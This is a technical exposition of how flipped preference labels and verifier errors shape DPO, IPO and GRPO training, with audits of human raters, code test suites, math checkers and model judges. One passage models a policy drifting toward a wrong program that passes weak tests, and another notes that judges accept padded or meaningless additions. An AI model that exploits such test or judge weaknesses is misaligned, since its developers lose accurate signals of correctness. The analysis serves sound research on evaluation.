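KTO can still use such a prompt, because each of the eight failed programs gets a bad label. Training on these labels makes the policy less likely to write those programs again, but doesn't show it what a correct one would look like.

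## What theory predicts when feedback is exact, wrong or missing

DPO has no stopping point when an executor always ranks program A above program C. If a critic sometimes picks C, there is a stopping point, and its distance depends on how often the critic does so.

### Exact feedback and the DPO margin

Let *m* be the margin, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of A relative to that of C:

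$$m = \log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(C\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C\mid x)}$$

Suppose A is truly better, but the critic flips the label with probability *e*. The average DPO loss on this pair is

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(\beta m) - e\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its derivative with respect to *m* is $-\beta\,(1-e-\sigma(\beta m))$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = 1-e$. The best margin is therefore

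$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With β at 0.1, this gives:

| Flip rate *e* | Best margin | Growth in the ratio of A's probability to C's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.9 | About a million times |
| 0.01 | 46.0 | About 10²⁰ times |
| 0 | Unbounded | Unbounded |

These margins are so large that the difference between 46 and infinity may not matter in a short run. DPO's push to widen the margin also weakens as the margin grows, with its coefficient falling to 2% of its starting value at a margin of 46.

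Human feedback can look just as exact. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that an answer people prefer 80% of the time may win every comparison in a small sample. Three comparisons all favour it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a single comparison is always unanimous. In a dataset with one label per pair, a wrong label limits the margins only if the policy cannot fit it along with all the others. If some policy gives every recorded winner a positive margin, the dataset is separable, and DPO can keep lowering the loss by widening all the margins at once, including those of the mislabelled pairs. A language model with billions of parameters can probably fit every label in many datasets.

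Classical RLHF has the same problem in theory. When every comparison of two responses favours the same one, a reward model fits the data best by making the difference between their scores infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

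### IPO's finite target

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is derived from a general objective that maximises some increasing function Ψ of the probability that an answer wins a comparison, minus a KL penalty with weight τ (the counterpart of β). When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both amount to choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, which has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% then gains 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% gains 2.3. IPO uses the probability itself, so the same two improvements gain 0.1 and 0.009, and the KL penalty can outweigh the second.

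For a dataset of preference pairs, the loss becomes a squared distance from a target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

When τ is 0.1, the target margin is 5. At that margin, the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's is about 150 times what it was before training. If the margin exceeds 5, the loss pushes it back down.

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the first is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the first answer all the probability for any τ. IPO's optimum gives it 62% when τ is 1 and 99.3% when τ is 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three fully ordered answers for 18,000 steps. The DPO policies ended up always giving the top answer at every τ they tried, while the IPO policies stayed closer to the reference when τ was large.

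In a longer ranking, the targets can conflict. Suppose the dataset contains all six pairs from the human ranking A, B, C, D equally often. IPO cannot give every pair a margin of 5, because margins add up. If A is 5 above B and B is 5 above C, then A is 10 above C. The best compromise puts neighbours 2.5 apart, which leaves A 7.5 above D.

Like DPO, IPO constrains only the difference between two answers, so it can raise the probability of answers that nobody judged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained with either method on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data lost accuracy on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics.

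### Flipped labels

Another way to keep the margin finite is to build a flip rate into the DPO loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of doing this. Write *L* for the DPO loss on the pair as labelled and *L′* for the loss with the labels swapped. The label-smoothed loss, which Mitchell called conservative DPO in 2023, mixes the two:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,L + e\,L'$$

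This loss has its minimum at the finite margin in the table above even if the critic never errs. A developer can therefore smooth an executor's labels with *e* at 0.01 just to stop the margin at 46. Smoothing adds to the effect of real errors instead of undoing them. If the critic flips 20% of labels and the developer also smooths by 20%, the preferred direction gets a weight of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the best margin falls from 13.9 to 7.5.

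Chowdhury and colleagues want a loss whose average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. Try a combination *aL* + *bL′*. The label is right with probability 1 − *e* and flipped with probability *e*, so on average the clean loss gets weight (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb* and the swapped one gets (1 − *e*)*b* + *ea*. Setting the first to 1 and the second to 0 gives

$$L_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

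Since *L′* − *L* equals β*m*, the corrected loss is also the ordinary DPO loss minus $\frac{e}{1-2e}\beta m$. The correction adds a push in the direction of the label that stays constant however wide the margin becomes. The push goes the wrong way when the label is wrong, but right labels outnumber wrong ones.

With *e* set to 0.2 and β at 0.1, the three losses compare as follows. The coefficients are in units of β.

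| Loss | Coefficient at the start | Best margin, no flips | Best margin, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | Unbounded | 13.9 |
| Smoothed | 0.30 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| Unbiased | 0.83 | Unbounded | Unbounded |

Smoothing and correcting for flipped labels have opposite effects. If the true order is deterministic, the unbiased loss recovers the loss on clean labels, which has no finite minimum, so a developer with a slightly unreliable executor may be better off with smoothing. Human critics disagree even when no labels are flipped, so correction makes more sense for their feedback, but it requires knowing the flip rate. If 62% of labels favour A, the true preference could be 62% with no flips or 70% with a flip rate of 20%, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their proofs and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

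The correction also makes the loss noisier. A single label shifts the unbiased loss by β*m*/(1 − 2*e*), so its variance is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}\,(\beta m)^2$$

Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the policy's error that is 1/(1 − 2*e*) times the bound for clean data, so matching the clean-data guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs. The proof applies to a simplified class of policies and assumes that the starting policy covers the relevant features well.

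| Flip rate | Weights on *L* and *L′* | Variance, in units of (β*m*)² | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 and −0.13 | 0.14 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 0.44 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 3 and −2 | 6 | 25 times |
| 0.49 | 25.5 and −24.5 | 625 | 2,500 times |

When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information and the formula breaks down. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies estimating that 20% to 40% of preference data has incorrect or ambiguous labels, so the rows with high error rates are plausible.

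Flipped labels have a simpler effect on IPO. A correct label sets the target margin at 1/(2τ) and a flipped one sets it at −1/(2τ), so if a fraction *e* of labels are flipped, the average target is (1 − 2*e*)/(2τ). With τ at 0.1 and *e* at 0.2, the margin on a repeatedly labelled pair settles at 3 instead of 5. The pair is still ranked correctly, and a developer who knows *e* can restore the margin by lowering τ.

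### Verifier errors and the index *J*

A verifier judges one answer at a time, so it can err in two ways, at different rates. Let FP be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer and FN the probability that it rejects a right one. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, a right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect verifier has *J* = 1. One that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has *J* = 0, whether it accepts 5% of them or 95%. If both error rates equal *e*, then *J* is 1 − 2*e*, the same factor as before.

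Suppose FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.3, so *J* is 0.6. Right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1. If the policy is right half the time, the average reward is 0.4, with right answers 0.3 above it and wrong ones 0.3 below. A perfect verifier would put them 0.5 above and below, so the errors leave 60% of the signal. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that this scaling is exact when an algorithm subtracts only the group mean.

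GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on the verifier's errors too. The average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/*s*, where $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and *p* is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. If the policy is right half the time, swapping the two error rates doesn't change this difference. If it is right 5% of the time, the difference is 1.78 with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, but 1.28 with the rates swapped. Most of this policy's answers are wrong, so a high false-positive rate adds more variation to the rewards than an equally high false-negative rate.

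### Does noise change the speed or the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use *J* to predict the course of training. They sort the possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring ways of solving it, some right and some wrong, and track *w*, the total probability of the wrong ones. Their analysis is "mean-field", meaning it replaces the random results of each sampled group with their average and treats training as a continuous process of tiny steps.

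The equation takes three steps to derive. A GRPO update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to *w*(1 − *w*) times the difference in average advantage between wrong and right answers. That difference is −*J*/*s*. A change in the log-odds then changes *w* itself by another factor of *w*(1 − *w*). With learning rate η, and one right and one wrong way of answering, the result is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

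Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. If *J* is zero, the only movement is random drift from sampling. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but the policy still ends at full accuracy. Their rule of thumb is that *J* = 0.5 requires about twice as many steps as a perfect verifier.

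The equation also implies that training is slow when *w* is near 0 or 1, and that it never starts if the policy has no chance of a right answer. If there are several right answers, the one most probable at the start eventually crowds out the others. For example, if the policy initially writes dense programs like B more often than readable ones like A, training on tests alone favours B, even though both always pass.

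The claim about the final outcome depends on having no KL penalty and unlimited time. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, *w* settles at an intermediate value. For positive *J*, this value is between zero and the reference model's share of wrong answers, and a weaker signal generally leaves it closer to the reference, so noise does affect final accuracy. Without a penalty, the speed of late progress depends on the kind of error. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/*t*² if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/*t* if there are some. Cutting that share to a tenth takes about three times as many steps in the first case and ten times as many in the second. Twice the compute will therefore not always make up for *J* = 0.5.

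Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They flipped the test results at random and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The table gives average accuracy on 594 held-out problems, where the model started at about 12.8%.

| *J* | FP | FN | Final accuracy | Change in points |
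|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Models improved or worsened according to the sign of *J*, as predicted. The runs provide little evidence about where noisy training eventually ends up, because they stopped after two passes through the data with the noisy runs still behind. Rad and colleagues take no position on the limit. The collapse at *J* = −0.1 is also much faster than the equation implies, since a signal that weak should move the policy slowly. This may happen because failing models write longer answers. The training software gives zero reward to any answer that hits the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers *J* further. A positive *J* doesn't always prevent collapse either. Gupta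 and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where *J* is 0.4.

At *J* = 0.3, the run with only false positives scored 1.4 points lower than the run with only false negatives, a difference of about eight of the 594 problems. Rad and colleagues say that this supports their late-time rates, but under those rates the run with only false positives should finish faster. The standard deviation *s* explains the result better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, *J*/*s* is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, so the run with false negatives should improve more than twice as fast at first. If that is right, false negatives could become the more harmful error once a policy answers most problems correctly.

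The same calculation gives the *J* = 0.7 run a starting speed of 1.54, the same as the run that had only false negatives, yet the *J* = 0.7 run gained nearly twice as much. A likely reason is that the mean-field analysis ignores groups in which every answer gets the same verdict.

### Groups without a signal

Suppose each of *G* programs passes independently with probability *p*. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G* and all of them pass with probability *p*^*G*, so the chance that the group gives GRPO and DPO no signal is

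$$(1-p)^G + p^G$$

| Chance that a program passes | No signal, *G* = 8 | No signal, *G* = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost 0 |
| 20% | 17% | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt the policy solves 95% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of some signal, a developer needs 59 samples at a pass rate of 5% and 299 at a pass rate of 1%. Average pass rates understate the problem. If half the prompts have a pass rate of zero and the other half 10%, the average is 5%, but 72% of groups of eight give no signal. Correlated verdicts within a group would raise that figure, and Gupta and Joshi report that answer checkers' mistakes tend to cluster this way.

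When correct answers are already rare, false negatives can leave many groups with no passes and therefore no training signal. In the Rad experiment, a model that is right 12.8% of the time and has 70% of its correct answers marked wrong has a pass rate of 3.8%, and 73% of its groups would contain no pass. With the more balanced errors of the *J* = 0.7 run, only about 6% of groups would lack a signal. By a rough calculation that allows for this difference and treats all problems as equally hard, the false-negative run should start learning at about 55% of the speed of the *J* = 0.7 run, which is close to the ratio of the measured gains (3.2 to 5.8).

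False positives reduce the number of silent groups, but they do so by rewarding wrong answers. If a policy is right 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, then the verifier accepts 13% of all answers and the share of silent groups falls from 66% to 33%. But 73% of the accepted answers are wrong, and GRPO gives a large positive advantage to wrong programs that passed.

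### When errors depend on the answer

When errors are random, such undeserved rewards fall equally on all wrong answers and average out over many groups. The formulas for flipped labels and for *J* assume this kind of randomness, in which the chance of an error depends only on an answer's true quality. A single flip rate, or one pair of rates for a verifier, then describes the critic completely.

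If a model judge always prefers the longer of two answers, it mislabels every pair in which the longer answer is worse. When such pairs make up 20% of a dataset, the average flip rate is 0.2, but the rate is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest. Repeating the comparisons does not help, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. The unbiased loss makes the problem worse, because on each mislabelled pair it initially pushes the model in the wrong direction with a coefficient of 0.83β, compared with 0.50β for plain DPO. A proper correction would need a separate flip rate for every pair, which means knowing what triggers the judge's errors.

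A verifier's *J* can change during training, as the weak test suite from the earlier example shows. Suppose half of the policy's programs are correct, 45% crash like D, and 5% work only for lists of odd length, like C. The tests accept every program of type C, reject every crash, and reject 30% of correct programs at random, perhaps because of an unreliable time limit. One wrong program in ten passes, so FP is 0.1, FN is 0.3 and *J* is 0.6, as in the random example.

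A type C program earns 1 on average, and a correct program earns 0.7. Accuracy rises at first because most wrong programs crash and training removes them. But as the crashes disappear, C makes up a growing share of the remaining wrong programs, which raises the false-positive rate. *J* reaches zero when C accounts for 70% of wrong programs and approaches −0.3 as the last crashes are removed. Once *J* is negative, the averaged GRPO update moves probability from correct programs to type C, even though the tests have not changed. Without the 30% of false rejections, both kinds would earn the same reward, so the tests would not favor correct programs over C.

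## Audits of human, test and model critics

The formulas for *J* and for flipped labels use the critic's error rates. Researchers measure these by running the critic on a fixed set of answers and comparing its verdicts with a reference standard, such as a larger test suite, a stronger model or people with more time. The standard contains mistakes too. In one audit of coding tests, the researcher could confirm only about half of the critic's apparent errors.

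The false-positive rate in *J* is the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts. Many audits instead report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, along with recall, the share of right answers that the critic accepts (one minus the false-negative rate). Precision depends on the proportion of answers that are right as well as on the critic. A checker with 99% precision and 86% recall accepts 0.9% of the wrong answers if half of all answers are right, but 7.8% of the wrong answers if 90% of all answers are right.

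### Human annotators

Preferences have no correct answers to check against, so audits of people mostly measure agreement. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used answers to everyday instructions generated by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 1,000 answers individually on a scale from 1 to 7. Other workers saw the same answers in 500 pairs and chose the better one or "equal". Four workers judged each answer and each pair. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, did both tasks for a larger set of answers.

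To measure agreement on the pairs, Bansal and colleagues took the majority verdict of three workers as correct and compared the fourth worker's verdict with it. A match earned one point, and a pair earned half a point if only one of the two verdicts was "equal". The fourth worker scored 62.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60.5%. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier work found human agreement of about 60%.

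The half points inflate these scores. In the paper's comparison of ratings and rankings, the workers' combined verdict was "equal" for 30.9% of the pairs. At that rate, a critic that always answered "equal" would score about 65%, more than the human did, and one that picked among the three options at random would score about 55%. All the answers came from one small model, and about 80% of them got ratings above the middle of the scale, so many pairs probably contained answers of similar quality. The scores therefore don't prove that the workers were careless.

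### Ratings against rankings

A developer can turn ratings into a ranking by comparing the scores of two answers. Bansal and colleagues checked how often this gives the same verdict as a direct comparison, and found that it does not for 59.4% of the human verdicts and 58% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Most of these mismatches involve ties:

| Verdicts from ratings and from direct comparison | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
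|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both "equal" | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| A winner in one, "equal" in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |

When both methods named a winner, they named opposite ones 34% of the time for people and 38% of the time for the model. These rates measure contradiction better than the headline 60%, but they are still high, since unrelated verdicts would conflict about half the time. Given how often each method returned each verdict, chance alone would make them match 33% of the time for people and 38% for the model. The actual rates were 40.6% and 42%.

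Different workers did the rating and the comparing, so some of the human mismatch is disagreement between people, but this can't explain the model's inconsistency. GPT-4 did somewhat better in a smaller check, with a mismatch on 50% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues found that inconsistent pairs had closer ratings than consistent ones, and suggest that people judge by particular qualities when two answers are close. In one of their examples, the workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the workers who rated them marked the denser one down.

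Whether judges rated or compared answers also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions, and human judges evaluated its picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers directly, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's pick 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's pick 45.1%. When the judges rated answers one at a time, the ratings-trained model improved the win rate by 5 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3 points.

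The comparison-trained model is ahead by six points or behind by less than one, depending on how the judges gave their verdicts. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about four points, so even the six-point lead is only suggestive. Bansal and colleagues saw the same pattern when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may therefore overestimate the improvement.

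### Length, style and cost

Length had no visible effect on these workers' preferences. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and the number of distinct words, a crude measure of style, was nearly the same (37.8 against 37.7). Bansal and colleagues warn against concluding that people never favour long answers, and mention other work that found a preference for length in creative writing. The answers in their study had a limit of 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

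The 6,000 human judgments cost $1,000, or about 17 cents each, with workers paid $18 an hour. GPT-3.5-Turbo cost about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison, which includes a second run with the answers swapped. A comparison by a crowd worker cost 13 times as much as one by the model, and the two agreed with the majority about equally often.

These workers judged short answers to ordinary requests. Code and advanced mathematics need experts, who cost more and also make mistakes.

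### Larger test suites for short programs

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems, each with a handful of tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) extended it with a tool called EvalPlus, which gets test inputs from a language model and then alters them automatically to produce many more. The result, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests. It showed that the original tests had accepted many wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9% on the extended set.

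Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version of HumanEval+ that is 47 times smaller and catches wrong programs about as well, so it must have less than twice as many tests as the original HumanEval. The choice of inputs matters more than their number. For example, a single list of even length is enough to expose the fault in program C.

The same project extended MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, from about 3 tests per problem to about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. Because this is a share of accepted programs, it implies a precision of about 85% and is not the false-positive rate in *J*.

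Zhang then checked whether programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were really wrong, using a pool of 2,821 from training runs. Under written rules approved by a human reviewer, only 47.6% were definitely wrong (confidence interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or in how the tests were run. Some tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem ruled out, or required a convention that the problem left open, and some programs hit a resource limit. Among programs from two other models, 45% and 63% were definitely wrong. If about half of the 15.3% are also real errors, roughly 7% of the programs that pass the original MBPP tests are wrong.

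Zhang's progress towards that figure shows how hard it is to judge even short programs. In an early hand check of 24 programs, 8 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In the next check, evidence overturned the verdicts on 6 of 20 programs that the audit had labelled definitely wrong. As the rules improved, the estimated share of real errors fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%.

The errors were also concentrated in certain problems. In the initial sample, 143 of the 216 training problems with enough data had no accepted program that failed the extra tests. On the other 73, the errors are not random, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time.

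### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code and must write a fix. The tests come from the project developers' own change. Some fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that the fix has broken nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems to weed out faulty ones, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

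A second review followed in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covers the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem that one of them flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems:

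- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. In one case, they import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name crashes before any test runs.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the description did not ask for. One description covers a single bug, but the original change fixed three bugs and the tests check all of them.
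- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% comes to 82 problems and applies only to a subset that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed on it. If every other problem is sound, the share for the whole set is 16%. Choosing problems this way also made the review much more likely to find tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept wrong ones. Three experts had approved each of these problems two years earlier, so the result also casts doubt on human critics.

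An audit by Rajan, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, checked the same benchmark for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong fixes. An automated search found such a fix for 18.4% of the sampled problems in a single attempt, and for 28.5% with repeated attempts.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In a parallel review, with five engineers per task, engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither figure includes faults the filter missed.

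This time OpenAI also counted tests that check too little, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, separately audited the whole set and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The two audits' results are closer than they seem, because a task with weak tests is still solvable. Without those tasks, OpenAI's shares drop to about 23% and 25%.

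All of these figures are shares of tasks. A narrow test may reject nearly every correct fix or only an unusual one, and a weak test may accept a wrong fix that no model would write. Neither audit therefore gives a false-positive or false-negative rate that could go into *J*.

### Why tests err in both directions

A test runs the code on one input and checks the result, so an incorrect program passes if it gives the right result on every input in the suite. A correct program can also fail if a test requires something the task didn't specify, such as a function's name, the order of a list, the wording of an error message or a running time.

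Adding tests makes it less likely that an incorrect program passes, but more likely that a correct one is rejected. Suppose each test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, independently of the others. About 0.3% of correct programs would then fail with 3 tests, and about 10% with 105. Real test faults are not independent, but the calculation helps explain why so many of the extra MBPP failures were not real errors.

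Correcting a test suite can go wrong in the same way. Rajan had a language model write new tests for tasks whose original tests had accepted wrong fixes. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the project's own solution. A procedure that ran each repair before accepting it fixed 9 of 11 such tasks for $3.60 in total.

More tests would still leave the readable program A tied with the dense program B. Tests can't measure maintainability either, because that requires predicting how easily someone else will understand and change the code later. A program can measure substitutes, such as the number of lines, but B would beat A by that measure. If a developer wants A to rank above B, a person or a model has to read the code.

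### Checkers for mathematical answers

Rule-based checkers for mathematics extract the final answer from a solution and compare it with a reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on 8,000 model answers to problems from four training datasets, with 1,000 problems from each. They compared the checkers' verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which agreed almost perfectly with human judges on 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

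All three checkers had a precision above 99% on answers from a strong reasoning model, but their average recall was only 86%, so they rejected one right answer in seven. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest of the four datasets and below 60% on general science questions. The typical failure is rejecting a right answer written in an unexpected form, such as 180 minutes where the reference is 3 hours, or 90° instead of 0.5π.

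Recall was also lower on answers from the stronger models in the study, partly because these models solve harder problems with more complicated answers. An unchanged checker's false-negative rate can therefore rise as the policy improves.

The share of right answers among rejected ones varies widely between audits. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were right. In Huang and colleagues' data the share was about 17%, judging by the precision of a verifier that guessed at random. The checkers could still be similar, because the share also depends on how often the policy is right. If a checker rejects 14% of right answers and every wrong one, right answers make up 12% of its rejections when the policy is right half the time and 36% when it is right 80% of the time.

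Small settings can matter more than the choice of software. In an audit by Xin that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of these answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on the kinds of answers it was meant to handle. Xin also found that one checker always accepts an answer that is off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because of a relative tolerance for rounding.

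The reference answers can also be wrong, which a better comparison rule would not fix. Gupta and Joshi report that about 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions have errors. Another project trained on answers that were supposed to be wrong, but 16.4% of them were right and had been misjudged because of incomplete references or failed comparisons.

### Model judges on mathematics

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a common view of the two kinds of automatic critic. Rules are precise but brittle, so they reject right answers in unusual forms, while model judges respond to superficial cues and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi give the rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and figures from another study for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics:

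| Critic | False positives | False negatives | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The reward model, unlike the language model, does not fit the common view. Corrupted answers may be easier to spot than natural mistakes, which would make the reward model's false-positive rate look too low but would not explain why it rejected so many correct answers.

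Huang and colleagues provide more evidence against the simple picture. They gave several model verifiers the reference answer and the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. About 17% of these responses were right, which makes it possible to estimate the false-positive rate from the average precision and recall:

| Verifier | Precision | False negatives | False positives (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
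| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 46% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 49% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79% | 41% | 3% |
| xVerify-3B, trained as a verifier | 90% | 22% | 2% |
| general-verifier, trained as a verifier | 90% | 14% | 2% |

All five verifiers wrongly rejected far more answers than they wrongly accepted. The cases were hard, with answers in forms that the rules had already failed to handle, although the verifiers could compare each answer with a reference. Even so, consulting a small model only when the rules rejected an answer raised overall recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. Later experiments show, however, that a verifier that is accurate on a fixed set may not work well in training.

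### Position and length

A judge's verdict should not depend on the order of the answers. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each pair of answers in both orders and recorded "equal" if the verdict changed. The prompt in their paper allows only two replies, the first answer or the second, so the order apparently decided the verdict in the pairs marked "equal". These made up 47.1% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random choices.

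GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model and these answers were close in quality, so the figure is weak evidence of how current judges handle clear-cut pairs. Judging each pair twice, once in each order, exposes the unstable verdicts and only doubles the number of calls. DPO then has to drop the pairs whose winner changes, because they have no clear preference. A developer who asks only once gets a winner for every pair but cannot tell which verdicts depended on the order.

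GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no preference for longer answers here. Its preferred answers averaged 49.0 words and the rejected ones 50.2. Bansal and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which other researchers took an answer containing a list and added a paraphrase of the same list. Model judges preferred the padded version, although it contained no new information. The two results are compatible, because length may matter little among short natural answers even if judges favor deliberate padding. The second result is more relevant to training, because a policy can learn to write longer answers. Many model judges also accept wrong or empty answers that contain certain short, meaningless additions, and larger judges are not reliably safer.

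### Correlated judges

Polling several judges only partly cancels out such errors, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 98% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent votes. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, an average correlation of 0.44 between their errors would be enough to produce this. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

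A panel of models may therefore agree strongly because its members share a bias. People can share a bias too, but a developer can recruit people with different backgrounds, whereas most frontier models learned from much of the same text.

### Hard items

Model judges are least accurate on hard problems, where feedback would be most useful. In a benchmark of verifiers that have a reference answer, accuracy on the hard items fell by about 20 points for general-purpose models and by 8 for the best systems. The problem is much worse without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without one rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them became stronger.

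That last figure means a false-positive rate of 83%. If the verifier had this rate and the 49% false-negative rate on the same problems, *J* would be −0.32, and the theory predicts that training would make the policy worse. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different subsets of the data, but a verifier that does well on average could easily have a negative *J* on the hardest problems.

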